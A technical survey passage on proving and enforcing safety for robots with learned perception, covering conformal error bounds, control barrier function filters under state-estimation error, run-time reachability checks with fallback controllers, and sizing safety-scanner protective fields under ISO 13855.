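The vehicle then acts as if it were in the most dangerous of these states. For example, if the car ahead could be 12 to 18 m away, the vehicle brakes as if the gap were 12 m.

The simulator tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 driving scenarios. The car completed all of them safely with perfect perception. With camera-based perception, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and hit the car ahead or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

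In the other 12 scenarios, the recordings showed that the true state had fallen outside the computed set. Miao and colleagues had learned the set from 5,000 recorded pairs of states and estimates, and it contained the true state in 91.2% of their test data. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller, while another had none in the same weather and on the same roads. This may be because each controller takes the car through different states, some of which are harder to estimate from camera images.

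The safety theorem also requires that states can be ranked by danger, so that any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. This makes sense for the distance to the car ahead but is less convincing for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane and one near the right edge may be in equal danger but need opposite commands.

### Deriving a bound from recorded runs

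Conformal prediction replaces the measured share in these contracts with a bound that holds with a chosen probability. The bound is valid for any error distribution, provided the recorded errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement.

Suppose N calibration runs each give one error. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places when all the errors are sorted by size. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest recorded error is therefore at least k/(N + 1). For a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, choose

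k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 runs and α = 5%, k is 19, so the bound is the largest recorded error. With 18 runs, k is still 19, but there are only 18 recorded errors, so the method gives no finite bound. In general, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 runs to give a finite bound.

A robot makes many estimates in a run, and errors at neighbouring steps are usually related, so a verifier cannot treat the errors within a run as exchangeable. It can instead compute a separate bound for each step, using the errors at that step in all the calibration runs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. For all the bounds to hold over 50 steps with 95% probability, each can have a failure probability of only 0.05/50 = 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration runs.

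| Separate bounds | Probability needed for each | Minimum calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, for the whole run | 95% | 19 |
| 9, one per region | 99.44% | 179 |
| 50, one per step | 99.9% | 999 |
| 70, one per step | 99.93% | 1,399 |

With exactly 999 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error at that step in any run, so one bad reading can determine it. The proof then has to allow for an error that large at that step in every run.

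Using only the largest error in each run avoids the union bound and needs just 19 runs. But if the largest errors occur at the corner, the proof also has to allow errors that large on the straight.

### Bounds by region for the racing car

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) computes a separate bound for each part of the hallway. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) tested an earlier version of the method only on a simulated car that climbs a hill. The newer study adds the racing car.

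The car's perception network is its only learned part. It takes 21 LiDAR rays and estimates the car's heading error and distance from a reference path. A particle filter then combines successive estimates with a model of the car's motion. The controller adds the heading and distance errors and steers 15° left or right, depending on the sign of the sum.

The team generated 4,000 runs of 50 steps, or 5 seconds, from starting positions in a box measuring 0.2 m by 1 m. Most of the large errors occurred near the corner. The team used 1,000 runs to choose the regions, another 1,000 to calculate the bounds and the remaining 2,000 for testing. Using the same runs to choose the regions and calculate the bounds could have made the bounds too small.

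A genetic algorithm chose where to cut the floor into rectangles. It started with 1,000 random sets of cuts. In each of 100 generations, it kept the better half and combined and randomly changed those sets to produce new candidates. The scoring favoured small bounds in regions the car visits often and early in the run, since early errors have more time to grow in the reachable set.

The algorithm also divided the 5% risk among the regions. It could allow a higher failure probability where that would shrink a large bound and a lower one where errors were small anyway. As long as the probabilities add up to 5%, the union bound still gives 95% for the whole run.

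A run's score in each region is its largest error while the car is there. If nine regions share the risk equally and all 1,000 calibration runs pass through a region, that region's bound is the fifth-largest score. If each of the 50 steps had its own bound instead, each bound would have to be the largest of the 1,000 errors at that step.

The Verisig program then computed the reachable set, allowing any error up to the local bound. Geng, Waite and colleagues compared the results with an earlier method by Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues that varies the bound by time step. The earlier method multiplies the error at each step by a chosen weight and uses the largest result as the run's single score, which avoids the union bound.

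| Bounds | Reachable area | Verified clearance | Computing time | Test runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 212.5 h | 97.5% |
| 8 regions | 2.469 m² | 21.12 cm | 211.0 h | 97.4% |
| By time, weights from 200 runs | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 195.5 h | 94.6% |
| By time, weights from 300 runs | 2.479 m² | 19.99 cm | 198.0 h | 94.7% |

The gain is small. The best area fell from 2.469 to 2.456 m², or about 0.5%, and the verified distance from the wall rose from 19.99 to 20.95 cm. The two time-based figures come from different runs. The comparison also sets the best of 12 region-based results against the best of three time-based ones, which slightly favours the regions. With only four regions, the verified clearance was about 16 cm, worse than with any of the time-based bounds.

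One likely reason for the small gain is that every car has the same throttle setting and reaches the corner at about the same time, so the time-based bounds already reflect where the car is. In the hill-climbing test, where a camera estimates the car's position, using seven regions reduced the total width of the reachable sets by 21%, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48.

Neither method reaches the 30 cm of clearance that the original racing-car study required, although the new starting box is also larger.

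### Merging paths to finish the proof

The controller's abrupt choice between left and right accounts for much of the 200 hours. If the estimated total error could be positive or negative, Verisig has to analyze both commands, so the number of paths can double at every step.

Geng, Waite and colleagues limit this growth by merging similar paths. When the number of paths exceeds a chosen maximum, the program groups those whose reachable sets have nearby centres and replaces each group with a single Taylor model. This model uses the group's average polynomial and an error interval wide enough to contain every member. The merged set is still an over-approximation, but it is looser than the separate sets.

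With at most 25 paths, the nine-region calculation took 49 hours but verified only 9 cm of clearance. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and verified 20.95 cm. Raising the limit to 300 nearly doubled the time and reduced the area by 6%, but the clearance stayed the same. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, and most of the merging happens later. Someone who needs only the clearance could therefore stop at 100 paths.

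### What the 95% means

By the theorem, the car stays inside the computed set for the whole run with at least 95% probability if the starting position and perception errors arise in the same way as in the calibration runs.

The probability is an average over starting positions, so the car could leave the set every time it starts in one small corner of the box and still meet the 95% target overall. The probability also applies to only one 5-second run. If runs were independent, the chance that the car stays in the set every time could be as low as 81% over four runs and 36% over 20.

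The 95% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. Someone with 19 runs has about a 14% chance of getting a bound that holds less than 90% of the time, because none of the runs included a large enough error. With 1,000 runs and a single bound, the bound will usually hold between about 93.6% and 96.4% of the time.

The 95% figure for the racing car applies to simulation, because Geng, Waite and colleagues simulated the calibration and test runs and report none on a physical car. They give reflected LiDAR rays as an example of why errors vary with position, but they do not mention missing rays when describing the racing-car data. The figure therefore does not estimate how often the real car would stay clear of the walls.

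### Why a new building, floor or controller voids the bound

An error bound estimated from the calibration runs is not reliable in conditions that change the errors. For example, a new building may have glass where the old one had plaster. A slippery floor can carry the car into positions that the calibration runs rarely reached, and it changes the equations of motion used in the proof.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) used a neural network to predict a region containing a landing pad from a real quadcopter's state and its estimate of the pad's position. The drone landed only if the region was small enough, and otherwise flew to a new position and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, compared with one of ten when it relied on its first estimate.

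The region did not contain the true position in 0.19% of measurements when the camera buffer held one image, as it had during training. With the same drone, camera and landing pad but a buffer of five images, which delayed the picture, the rate rose to 11.05%. The 0.19% is uncertain because Sun, Yang and Mitra describe about 300 test measurements per setting, and one miss in 300 would be 0.33%.

Changing the controller can invalidate the bound even if the building and the sensor stay the same. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about errors in a motion model, but the same reasoning applies to perception. Let x be a robot's distance from a wall and u its command. In the designer's model, the distance grows at the rate u, but in reality it shrinks at the rate (1 + x)·u. The model's error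 is therefore (2 + x)·|u|.

During calibration, the controller always gives a negative command, so the robot moves away from the wall and every run is safe. The designer computes a valid bound r on the model's error in those runs. To be cautious, the designer then builds a new controller that, at the wall, allows only commands for which the model predicts movement away from it at a speed of at least r. The command u must then be at least r, which drives the real robot into the wall. The model's error there is at least 2r.

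The example is extreme because the model has the direction of motion wrong, but the circularity is general. The bound determines the controller, which determines the states the robot visits and therefore the perception errors. Geng, Waite and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same controller in the calibration runs and the proof. If the proof failed and they changed the steering rule, they would need new calibration runs.

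People and other robots can cause the same problem. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a robot that keeps a larger distance after calibration. The people and robots around it react to its new behaviour, so their movements no longer match the recordings.

### The price of restoring the guarantee

The most direct remedy is to calibrate again under the new conditions. With the same nine regions for the racing car and the risk divided equally among them, each region needs at least 179 new runs that pass through it. At 5 seconds each, 179 runs take only about 15 minutes of driving. Measuring the car's true position and heading at every step, without relying on the LiDAR estimate, would probably take much more work.

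If every new bound is no larger than the old one and the motion model still applies, the existing proof still holds. Otherwise the verifier has to repeat the reachability calculation, which takes about 200 hours and may fail.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use new runs to test whether an existing model of perception error still applies. They divide the states into cells and, for each cell, record a range for the probability of each size of error. In a new environment, they count the errors again and calculate how likely the new probabilities are to lie within the old ranges. This gives a two-part guarantee, such as 90% confidence that the system is safe with at least 95% probability.

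Peper and colleagues summarise the cells by their median confidence, because the lowest value can be misleadingly small when some cells have little data. But the median can stay high when perception fails in fewer than half the cells. For the racing car, a new reflective panel might affect only the cells near the corner, which matter most. Their theorem is more conservative and requires good data in every cell.

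A bound can also allow for some change in advance. Suppose that moving to a new building changes the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points. A bound calibrated to hold 98% of the time in the old building then holds at least 95% of the time in the new one. Calibrating to 98% takes 49 runs instead of 19, and the larger bound makes the proof harder. If the change could be 5 points or more, no bound from the old recordings can guarantee 95%. One mirror at the corner could affect every run, and nobody can know the size of the change without data from the new building.

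Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, generate data with a diffusion model instead of using one fixed set of recordings. They enlarge the conformal bound to allow for differences between the generated and real data. They tested safety under changed conditions in a simulator.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list the drawbacks of other methods. Some give more weight to recordings that resemble the new conditions, but they require an estimate of how much more or less likely each case is under those conditions. Others assume the new conditions lie within a known distance of the old ones. Adaptive methods adjust the bound as errors occur but generally don't guarantee the robot's safety.

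Their own method changes the controller gradually. After each set of runs, it calculates how much a small change in the controller could increase the error and adds that amount to the bound. The robot then drives with the updated controller to collect data for the next change. This preserves the probability guarantee from one update to the next, but each update requires new runs and a limit on how strongly the robot's path responds to the change.

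## Checking a learned controller's commands while the robot runs

Without a floor plan, nobody can predict which scan a robot will receive at each position, so any guarantee has to come from live measurements. A run-time check provides that guarantee one command at a time. The learned controller proposes a command, and a small program examines the command and its consequences, then accepts it, changes it or hands control to a simpler controller. In the simplest version, the program never analyses the controller's network, so the network can be any size.

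### The control barrier condition

A control barrier function B(x) is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Suppose the state changes at the rate

dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)·u,

where F describes how the robot moves without a command and G describes the effect of the command u. The check, usually called a safety filter, allows only commands for which

dB/dt ≥ −γ·B.

The constant γ is the gain, with units of inverse seconds. B may fall quickly far from danger, where it is large, but it must not fall at the edge of the safe set, where it is zero.

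This condition keeps the robot safe because it prevents e^(γt)·B from decreasing. The derivative of that product is e^(γt)·(dB/dt + γB), which the condition keeps nonnegative. So B(t) ≥ e^(−γt)·B(0), and if B starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative.

By the chain rule, dB/dt = p(x) + q(x)·u, where p(x) is the rate at which B changes when the command u is zero, and q(x)·u is the command's contribution. In a given state, dB/dt is linear in u, so a standard solver can quickly find the allowed command closest to the one the network proposed.

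Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and B is its distance d from the wall. At speed v, B falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γ·d. With a gain γ of 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1 m/s when it is 1 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away. If it always drives at the limit, it covers 63% of the remaining distance every second and never reaches the wall.

This example assumes that the robot changes speed instantly. With a gain of 2 per second, the filter would allow 5 m/s at a distance of 2.5 m, but a robot that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 4.2 m to stop. A barrier for such a robot must account for its speed, for example B = d − v²/(2b), where b is the braking rate. With this barrier, B ≥ 0 is almost the invariant that Mitsch and colleagues proved. When B reaches zero, the condition requires full braking.

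### Adding the measurement error

The filter doesn't know the true state x, only an estimate x̂. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the condition to allow for the difference. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, restate it in a form equivalent to

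p(x̂) + q(x̂)·u + γB(x̂) − δ·(L_p + L_B + L_q·|u|) ≥ 0.

δ is the largest possible distance between the estimate and the true state. The constants L_p, L_B and L_q are the most that p, γB and q can change per unit change in the state. Moving from the estimate to the true state can therefore lower p by at most δ·L_p, γB by δ·L_B and q·u by δ·L_q·|u|. So if the inequality holds at the estimate, the original condition holds at the true state.

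In the wall example, p is always 0 and q is always −1, so only the L_B term remains. With a gain of 1 per second, a measured distance of 1 m and an error of up to 5 cm, the allowed speed is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 m/s.

If the ray drops, for instance because a polished panel deflects it, the sensor reads 5 m and the filter allows 4.95 m/s, although the wall is still 1 m away. The 4 m error is 80 times the assumed bound, so the guarantee no longer holds. Setting δ to 4 m would cover this case, but the filter would then require the robot to back away at 3 m/s whenever the sensor correctly measured 1 m.

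The L_q term matters when the effect of a command is uncertain. Suppose a robot is driving almost parallel to a wall, at 87° to the perpendicular, and its heading estimate may be wrong by 6°. Driving forwards might bring it closer to the wall or take it further away, and so might reversing. In general, if |q(x̂)| is no larger than δ·L_q, a stronger command adds at least as much uncertainty as benefit, so the condition can hold only if it already holds with zero command. A system may therefore have an ordinary barrier but no measurement-robust one.

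Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway. They also used the condition to calculate how much error a learned perception module may make.

### Filters for uncertain state estimates

Nanayakkara and colleagues propose a filter that can be designed without knowing δ. It subtracts c₁·|q| + c₂·|q|² from the left side of the ordinary condition, where the designer chooses the constants c₁ and c₂. With small errors, the filter still keeps the robot in the original safe set. If the errors are larger, but within limits, the robot may leave that set but stays in an enlarged one, and δ is needed only to calculate how large that set is.

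The enlarged set can be useless when the LiDAR has a fault. In the wall example with both constants set to 0.1, the filter allows v ≤ d − 0.2 and tolerates errors of up to 20 cm. If every reading were 4 m too long, the enlarged set would extend 3.8 m beyond the wall.

Larger constants let the filter tolerate larger errors but make the robot's motion overly conservative. In a simulated corridor, the ordinary filter failed with errors of only 0.1 in each coordinate. With both constants at 2 and the same errors, the robot stayed near the centre line and hardly followed its planned route. Very large constants can reduce this tolerance, because small changes in the estimate then cause large changes in the command.

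*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) calls both of these filters point-based because they evaluate the condition at the estimate and subtract a margin. Set-based filters instead search for one command that is safe in every state consistent with the estimate. If an obstacle is almost straight ahead and may be slightly to the left or right, no swerve is safe for every position it might have, so the robot slows down or gets stuck.

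Rober and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their filter takes the worst case of p + γB over all possible states but evaluates q only at the estimate. After choosing a command, the filter calculates how much lower q·u could be in the other possible states. If the command satisfies the condition by at least that amount, it is proven safe; otherwise, its safety is unproven. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a trained network, which is faster but has no formal guarantee.

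They simulated a quadrotor 1,000 times with each filter. At the higher of two reported error levels, the ordinary filter violated a safety limit in 17.7% of runs. Nanayakkara and colleagues' filter did so in 15.5% or 3.8%, depending on its constants. A set-based filter had no violations but ran out of time in 2% of runs, and each calculation took about 45 milliseconds. Both versions of Rober and colleagues' filter completed every run safely. The first took about 2.3 milliseconds per step and the learned one about 0.6. The comparison did not include Dean and colleagues' filter.

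On a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, the learned version avoided both obstacles in all ten runs, while the ordinary filter did so in seven. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm. If the two filters were equally safe, chance would put all three collisions in the ordinary filter's runs about one time in ten. The team gave the robot the obstacle positions at the start, so the test did not involve obstacle sensing.

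A filter can also use probabilities in place of a fixed bound. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) assumes that errors follow a bell curve and can grow with the size of the measurement. Its barrier uses the average distance in the worst cases. For an estimate of 1 m with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the average over the worst 5% of cases is 0.90 m.

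Each new measurement can shift the estimate abruptly, so the method only limits the probability that the estimate jumps out of the safe set. Walia and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. A dropped ray would again break the assumption about measurement noise, since a 4 m error is 80 standard deviations.

### Building a barrier from sensor readings

The wall example needs only one distance. In an unknown building, the filter needs a barrier around every visible surface, and the barrier has to be smooth so that the program can calculate its rate of change. The distance to the nearest LiDAR point is not smooth, because the direction away from that point jumps whenever a different point becomes the nearest.

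Keyumarsi, Atman and Gusrialdi (2023) build the barrier online from LiDAR data. *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions* (Mootz, Mojtahedi and Akhavian, 2026) cites this work as an example of a smooth safety function built with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process estimates a function everywhere from its values at a few points, and the influence of each point fades with distance.

*Dynamic Log-Gaussian Process Control Barrier Function for Safe Robotic Navigation* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds obstacle velocities to this approach. *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes* (Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano, 2026) uses a barrier that guarantees a minimum distance. *BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) uses a learned barrier to train a controller. Mootz and colleagues replace the LiDAR with a radar that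 measures closing speed.

| Method | What the proof covers | Sensing assumption | Hardware test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | The barrier's shape around measured points | LiDAR points and velocities estimated from them | No |
| Zarabini and colleagues | A minimum distance from all obstacles | Points cover every obstacle's whole boundary; obstacle speed has a known limit | No |
| Chauhan and Garg | No safety proof for the trained controller | LiDAR rays with a short range | No |
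| Mootz and colleagues | A minimum distance from each detected point in the forward corridor | Radar errors stay within bounds and detections never lapse | Yes, on a four-legged robot |

Yin and colleagues point out two weaknesses in earlier Gaussian-process barriers. These barriers treat obstacles as stationary during each control cycle, and they become flat far from the measured points, which can delay the robot's response. Their program groups the LiDAR points into clusters, encloses each cluster in an ellipse and tracks the ellipses from scan to scan to estimate velocities. The barrier is

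B = −c·ln(μ) − s,

where μ is the value of the Gaussian process, equal to 1 at every measured point and close to 0 far away. The constants c and s set the scale and the safety margin. For a single point at distance r, B = c·r²/(2ℓ²) − s, where ℓ sets how quickly the point's influence fades. With the constants from their illustration (c = 1, s = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.9), B reaches zero 40 cm from the point, if lengths are in metres.

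With several points, the theorem doesn't establish how far the edge of the safe set lies from a real wall, because its proof relies on every point contributing positively to μ, which is not always true. For example, when three points lie in a row, spaced ℓ/2 apart, the middle point has a weight of about −3.2.

Zarabini and colleagues do establish such a distance. In their example, a point at the front of the robot must stay at least 45 cm from every obstacle. They add 16 cm because obstacles can move at up to 0.19 m/s and each scan stays in use for 0.84 s. They add another 28 cm because part of an obstacle's boundary may lie that far from the nearest measured point, and about 1 cm for the smoothing. The edge of the safe set is therefore about 90 cm from the nearest measured point, twice the required distance.

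The 28 cm limit applies to the whole boundary of each obstacle. A LiDAR cannot see an obstacle's far side, so it does not meet this condition as stated, and Zarabini and colleagues simulated an overhead camera instead. Several dropped rays in a row could also violate the condition on the near side. The theorem also assumes that the filter always finds an allowed command.

Chauhan and Garg's controller is a transformer, a type of network that processes sequences. Its input is the last 12 observations and the commands between them. The training program predicts the next six steps, and a second network, the learned barrier, scores how safe they are. An optimisation program then finds the smallest corrections that satisfy the barrier condition. The transformer learns to imitate these corrections, but nothing checks its commands after training.

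In 96 simulated runs per robot, the version that learned its own motion model avoided collisions in 100% of runs with a simple point robot, 97.9% with a car and 94.8% with a small drone. A conventional planner that optimises several steps ahead had similar rates of 99.0%, 97.9% and 93.8%. The transformer took about 5 microseconds per command, while the planner took 2.8 to 9.3 milliseconds.

### Measuring the closing speed

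Computing a barrier around moving obstacles requires their speed as well as their distance. With a conventional LiDAR, the robot has to estimate speed from successive scans, but radar can measure it within one frame using the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when it reflects off something moving towards or away from the sensor.

Mootz and colleagues use the barrier B = R − R_safe, where R is the distance to a detected point and R_safe is the required distance. The radar directly measures dR/dt, the rate at which B changes. For a point at angle φ to the robot's heading, the highest allowed forward speed is

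v + (dR/dt + γ·(R − R_safe) − ε) / cos φ,

where v is the robot's present speed and ε allows for measurement error. The formula adds v because dR/dt already includes the robot's own motion. If several points are in view, the lowest limit applies, so a distant object that is approaching can restrict the robot more than a nearby stationary one.

The margin ε, which combines possible errors in closing speed, the robot's own speed, angle and distance, is 0.258 m/s. With a required distance of 50 cm and a gain of 1 per second, the robot should stop 75.8 cm from a stationary object. In ten runs, a Unitree Go1 stopped 77.7 cm away on average.

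The team compared the radar with other sources of closing speed in 508 simulated encounters, all of which the robot could survive by retreating in time. The robot got too close in 2 encounters with the Doppler measurement, in 15 and 25 with two kinds of filter that estimated the speed from successive distances, and in 280 when the program assumed that every obstacle was stationary.

A larger margin did not close the gap within the tested range. On the real robot, the filters that used distances from the radar or a depth camera started the retreat 0.08 to 0.25 s later than the filter that used the Doppler measurement. The tests did not include a LiDAR.

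### Switching to a fallback controller

A barrier filter checks one command at a time, while a run-time reachability check computes the set of positions the robot could reach under the learned controller over the next several steps. If that set overlaps an obstacle, a fallback controller takes over.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, in *Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System* (2024). The robot had to turn left in a walled area. The team trained the robot's network on 100 example runs without obstacles, then placed obstacles of random size in the robot's path. The POLAR-Express program computed the reachable set every 0.2 s. The fallback controller steered the robot anticlockwise around an obstacle at a constant distance, and the network resumed control once its reachable set was clear again.

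Looking further ahead made the robot react earlier and use the fallback more.

| Steps ahead | Time under fallback control | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.0 s | 27.0% |
| 15 | 22.4 s | 27.9% |
| 20 | 25.2 s | 30.6% |
| 30 | 29.0 s | 32.5% |

These figures imply that the whole run took about 78 s with 10 steps and 89 s with 30. Some of the extra switching may have been unnecessary, because the over-approximation gets looser with every step. Calculating more steps also took longer, so the program checked less often.

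A localisation program compared the scan with a map to estimate the robot's position and heading, and the network received only those three numbers. This made the reachability calculation much easier than one with 21 rays. The method therefore needs a map of the walls, although the LiDAR can find new obstacles during the run. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the calculation treats the estimated starting position as exact. If the estimate could be 5 cm off, the calculation would have to start from every position within 5 cm of it.

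Yang and colleagues also assume that the fallback controller is safe and can always bring the robot to a point where the network can resume. They acknowledge that the fallback might lead to a state from which the network cannot recover.

### Computing the danger zone in advance

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis calculates which states lead to a collision in the worst case. It normally assumes that the controller has access to the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) removes this assumption for a fixed controller. Its analysis assumes instead that the perception error takes its most harmful value at every moment.

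The calculation works backwards from the end of the period. Let m(x) be the distance from failure in state x, with negative values inside an obstacle. In discrete steps, the value V is

V_k(x) = min( m(x), the lowest V_(k+1)(f(x, c(x + e))) over all allowed errors e ),

where f gives the next state, c is the controller and e is the perception error. At the last step, V equals m. If V is positive, no allowed sequence of errors can cause a failure before the end of the period. Lin and colleagues solve the continuous-time version on a grid. If the controller is a network, they first bound the commands it could give in each grid cell.

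In one test, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and has to stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line for 20 s. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The controller passed with error bounds that covered 99.68% of the recorded errors, but failed with bounds that covered 99.7%. With different steering constants, it passed with the 99.7% bounds as well. The guarantee doesn't cover errors outside the bounds, and a dropped ray on a LiDAR robot could easily cause such an error.

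In the second test, a simulated rover uses such a calculation while driving in the dark. Its position error grows by up to 10 cm in each coordinate every second until it turns on its headlights. The program calculates in advance how long the rover can safely drive without lights from each state, and the rover turns them on before that time runs out. Simulating 10,000 runs from each state with random errors missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found.

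Both tests were simulations with known obstacles. Bounding the rover network's commands took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and solving for V took another 20 s, so a robot could not repeat the calculation for every scan. The rover's grid has 100 points along each of four coordinates, or 100 million points in total, and a grid grows quickly with each added coordinate.

### Checks that fail during a run

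Sometimes no allowed command exists. In Mootz and colleagues' simulations, this happened in 52 of 560 encounters because the obstacle approached faster than the robot could retreat. Their filter then commands the fastest retreat but cannot guarantee safety. Chauhan and Garg explain that a series of allowed commands can also lead to a state with none left, because an ordinary barrier condition covers only the present moment. A robot might, for example, enter a narrowing gap in which moving away from one wall brings it closer to the other. A barrier that accounts for the robot's braking and steering limits can prevent this when the obstacles are known.

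Delayed sensor data adds to the distance error. At 0.95 m/s, a robot travels almost 5 cm in 50 milliseconds, so a scan that old nearly doubles the 5 cm error in the wall example. Including the delay lowers the allowed speed to about 0.90 m/s. The robot may also respond slowly; the Go1, for example, takes 0.15 to 0.20 s to act on a command. Most of the proofs assume that the filter updates continuously. If the filter in the wall example instead holds each command for a time T, it is safe only if γ·T is at most 1. Otherwise the robot can cover more than the remaining distance before the next update.

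A filter also can't respond to an obstacle missing from its data, for example because the obstacle is hidden, stands between two rays or returns no reflection. When Mootz and colleagues reduced the chance of detecting an obstacle in each radar frame to 60%, the number of encounters in which the robot got too close rose from 2 to 7 with Doppler, and from 25 to 101 with one of the distance-based filters.

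Their robot keeps a missing object in memory for up to eight frames, or 0.4 s. A LiDAR filter could similarly treat a maximum-range reading as unknown space and keep the last measured distance, minus the distance travelled since. This would help with a brief dropout but not with a panel that the scanner never detected. It would also slow the robot at doorways, where the measured distance correctly jumps when a ray moves past the door frame.

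Even a good fallback controller can start too late. Suppose the racing car had brakes and used a check that runs every 0.2 s and takes 0.2 s to finish. An obstacle that comes into view just after a check begins may go unnoticed for 0.4 s. At top speed, the car travels 0.96 m in that time and needs another 0.96 m to brake, so the obstacle has to come into view at least 1.92 m away. The Turtlebot's top speed is 0.22 m/s, so it would travel only 9 cm in the same 0.4 s.

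It is safer to accept a command only if a safe emergency manoeuvre will still be available when the next check takes effect, a rule that Orzechowski and colleagues use for new plans. If the check only looks for collisions within the chosen number of steps, it may accept a command that leaves the fallback too little room to act. For a slow indoor robot, the manoeuvre can be as simple as a protective stop, as long as the robot has room to complete it.

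## Stopping the robot with a separate safety scanner

Factory vehicles often carry a safety laser scanner, a planar LiDAR certified for protecting people, which can stop the robot independently of the learned controller and any software that analyses its commands. An engineer draws a protective field around the robot in the scanner's configuration software. When the scanner detects something inside the field, it switches off its output signals and the robot brakes. Unlike the filters described above, the scanner cannot adjust a command and can only stop the robot. However, nobody has to analyse the learned controller, because its commands cannot delay the stop.

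The nanoScan3, made by the German manufacturer SICK, is a typical safety scanner. It has a protective field of up to 3 m over an angle of 275°, and its housing is 80 mm high. The planning steps in SICK's manual, *nanoScan3 Pro I/O* (2024), include an allowance for reflections and the time needed to switch between fields, as well as a restart interlock, which keeps the machine stopped until someone resets it.

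### What the standards cover

One standard, IEC 61496-3, covers the scanner itself, and another, ISO 13855, covers how far the field must extend.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the fourth edition of IEC 61496-3, defines detection capability as the ability to detect specified test pieces in a specified zone. For a planar scanner, the test piece is a cylinder whose diameter is the smallest object size that the maker guarantees the scanner will detect. The standard applies to sizes from 30 to 200 mm. Its tests include several sources of error that affect ordinary LiDARs, such as multiple reflections, bright backgrounds and interference between devices.

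The standard has no tests for outdoor use, does not cover distinguishing a person from a pallet, and leaves the size of the field for others to decide. Because the tests require specialised measurement, IEC recommends independent expert review. It considers a device unsuitable for safety use if high confidence in it cannot be established.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 13855, defines the separation distance as the minimum distance needed between the sensor's detection zone and the hazard to prevent a person from reaching the hazard before the dangerous motion ends. The standard applies to people aged 14 and over, and excludes running, jumping and falling. A robot in a primary school therefore needs a further safety argument.

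Standards for particular machines take precedence over the general standard, ISO 13855. A designer therefore has to start from ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks or ISO 10218 for industrial robots, and use ISO 13855 where those standards refer to it or set no distance of their own.

A separate standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. ABB's product page *SICK* lists a scanner kit for robot arms at performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 4,000 hours a year, could therefore have up to four such failures a year. Each would injure someone only if a person was in the way. The rate covers only equipment faults, not cases where a working scanner misses someone outside its plane.

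### How long the field has to be

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula for a fixed machine as

S = K·T + D + Z.

K is the person's approach speed, which is 1.6 m/s for walking. T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped. If engineers measure T, they use the highest of ten measurements. D is the distance a part of the body can reach past the edge of the field before the scanner responds. Z covers effects such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

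A moving robot also travels towards the person, so the 2024 edition adds a term for its movement:

S_M = v·T − (d/2)·t_m² + (a/2)·t_c².

Here v is the robot's speed, d its deceleration, t_m the braking time, a its possible acceleration and t_c the response time of the safety system. If the robot is not accelerating, S_M equals the ordinary stopping distance.

Suppose the scanner takes 0.08 s to respond, the controls and brakes take another 0.12 s, and the robot then slows at 1 m/s². The measurement allowance is 10 cm, and D is zero for simplicity. At 1 m/s the robot covers 0.20 m before braking and 0.50 m while braking. It stops after 1.2 s, during which a person walks 1.92 m. The field must therefore be 0.20 + 0.50 + 1.92 + 0.10 = 2.72 m long.

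| Robot speed | Stopping distance | Distance walked by the person | Field if the person stands still | Field if the person walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.23 m | 1.12 m | 0.33 m | 1.45 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.70 m | 1.92 m | 0.80 m | 2.72 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.43 m | 2.72 m | 1.53 m | 4.25 m |
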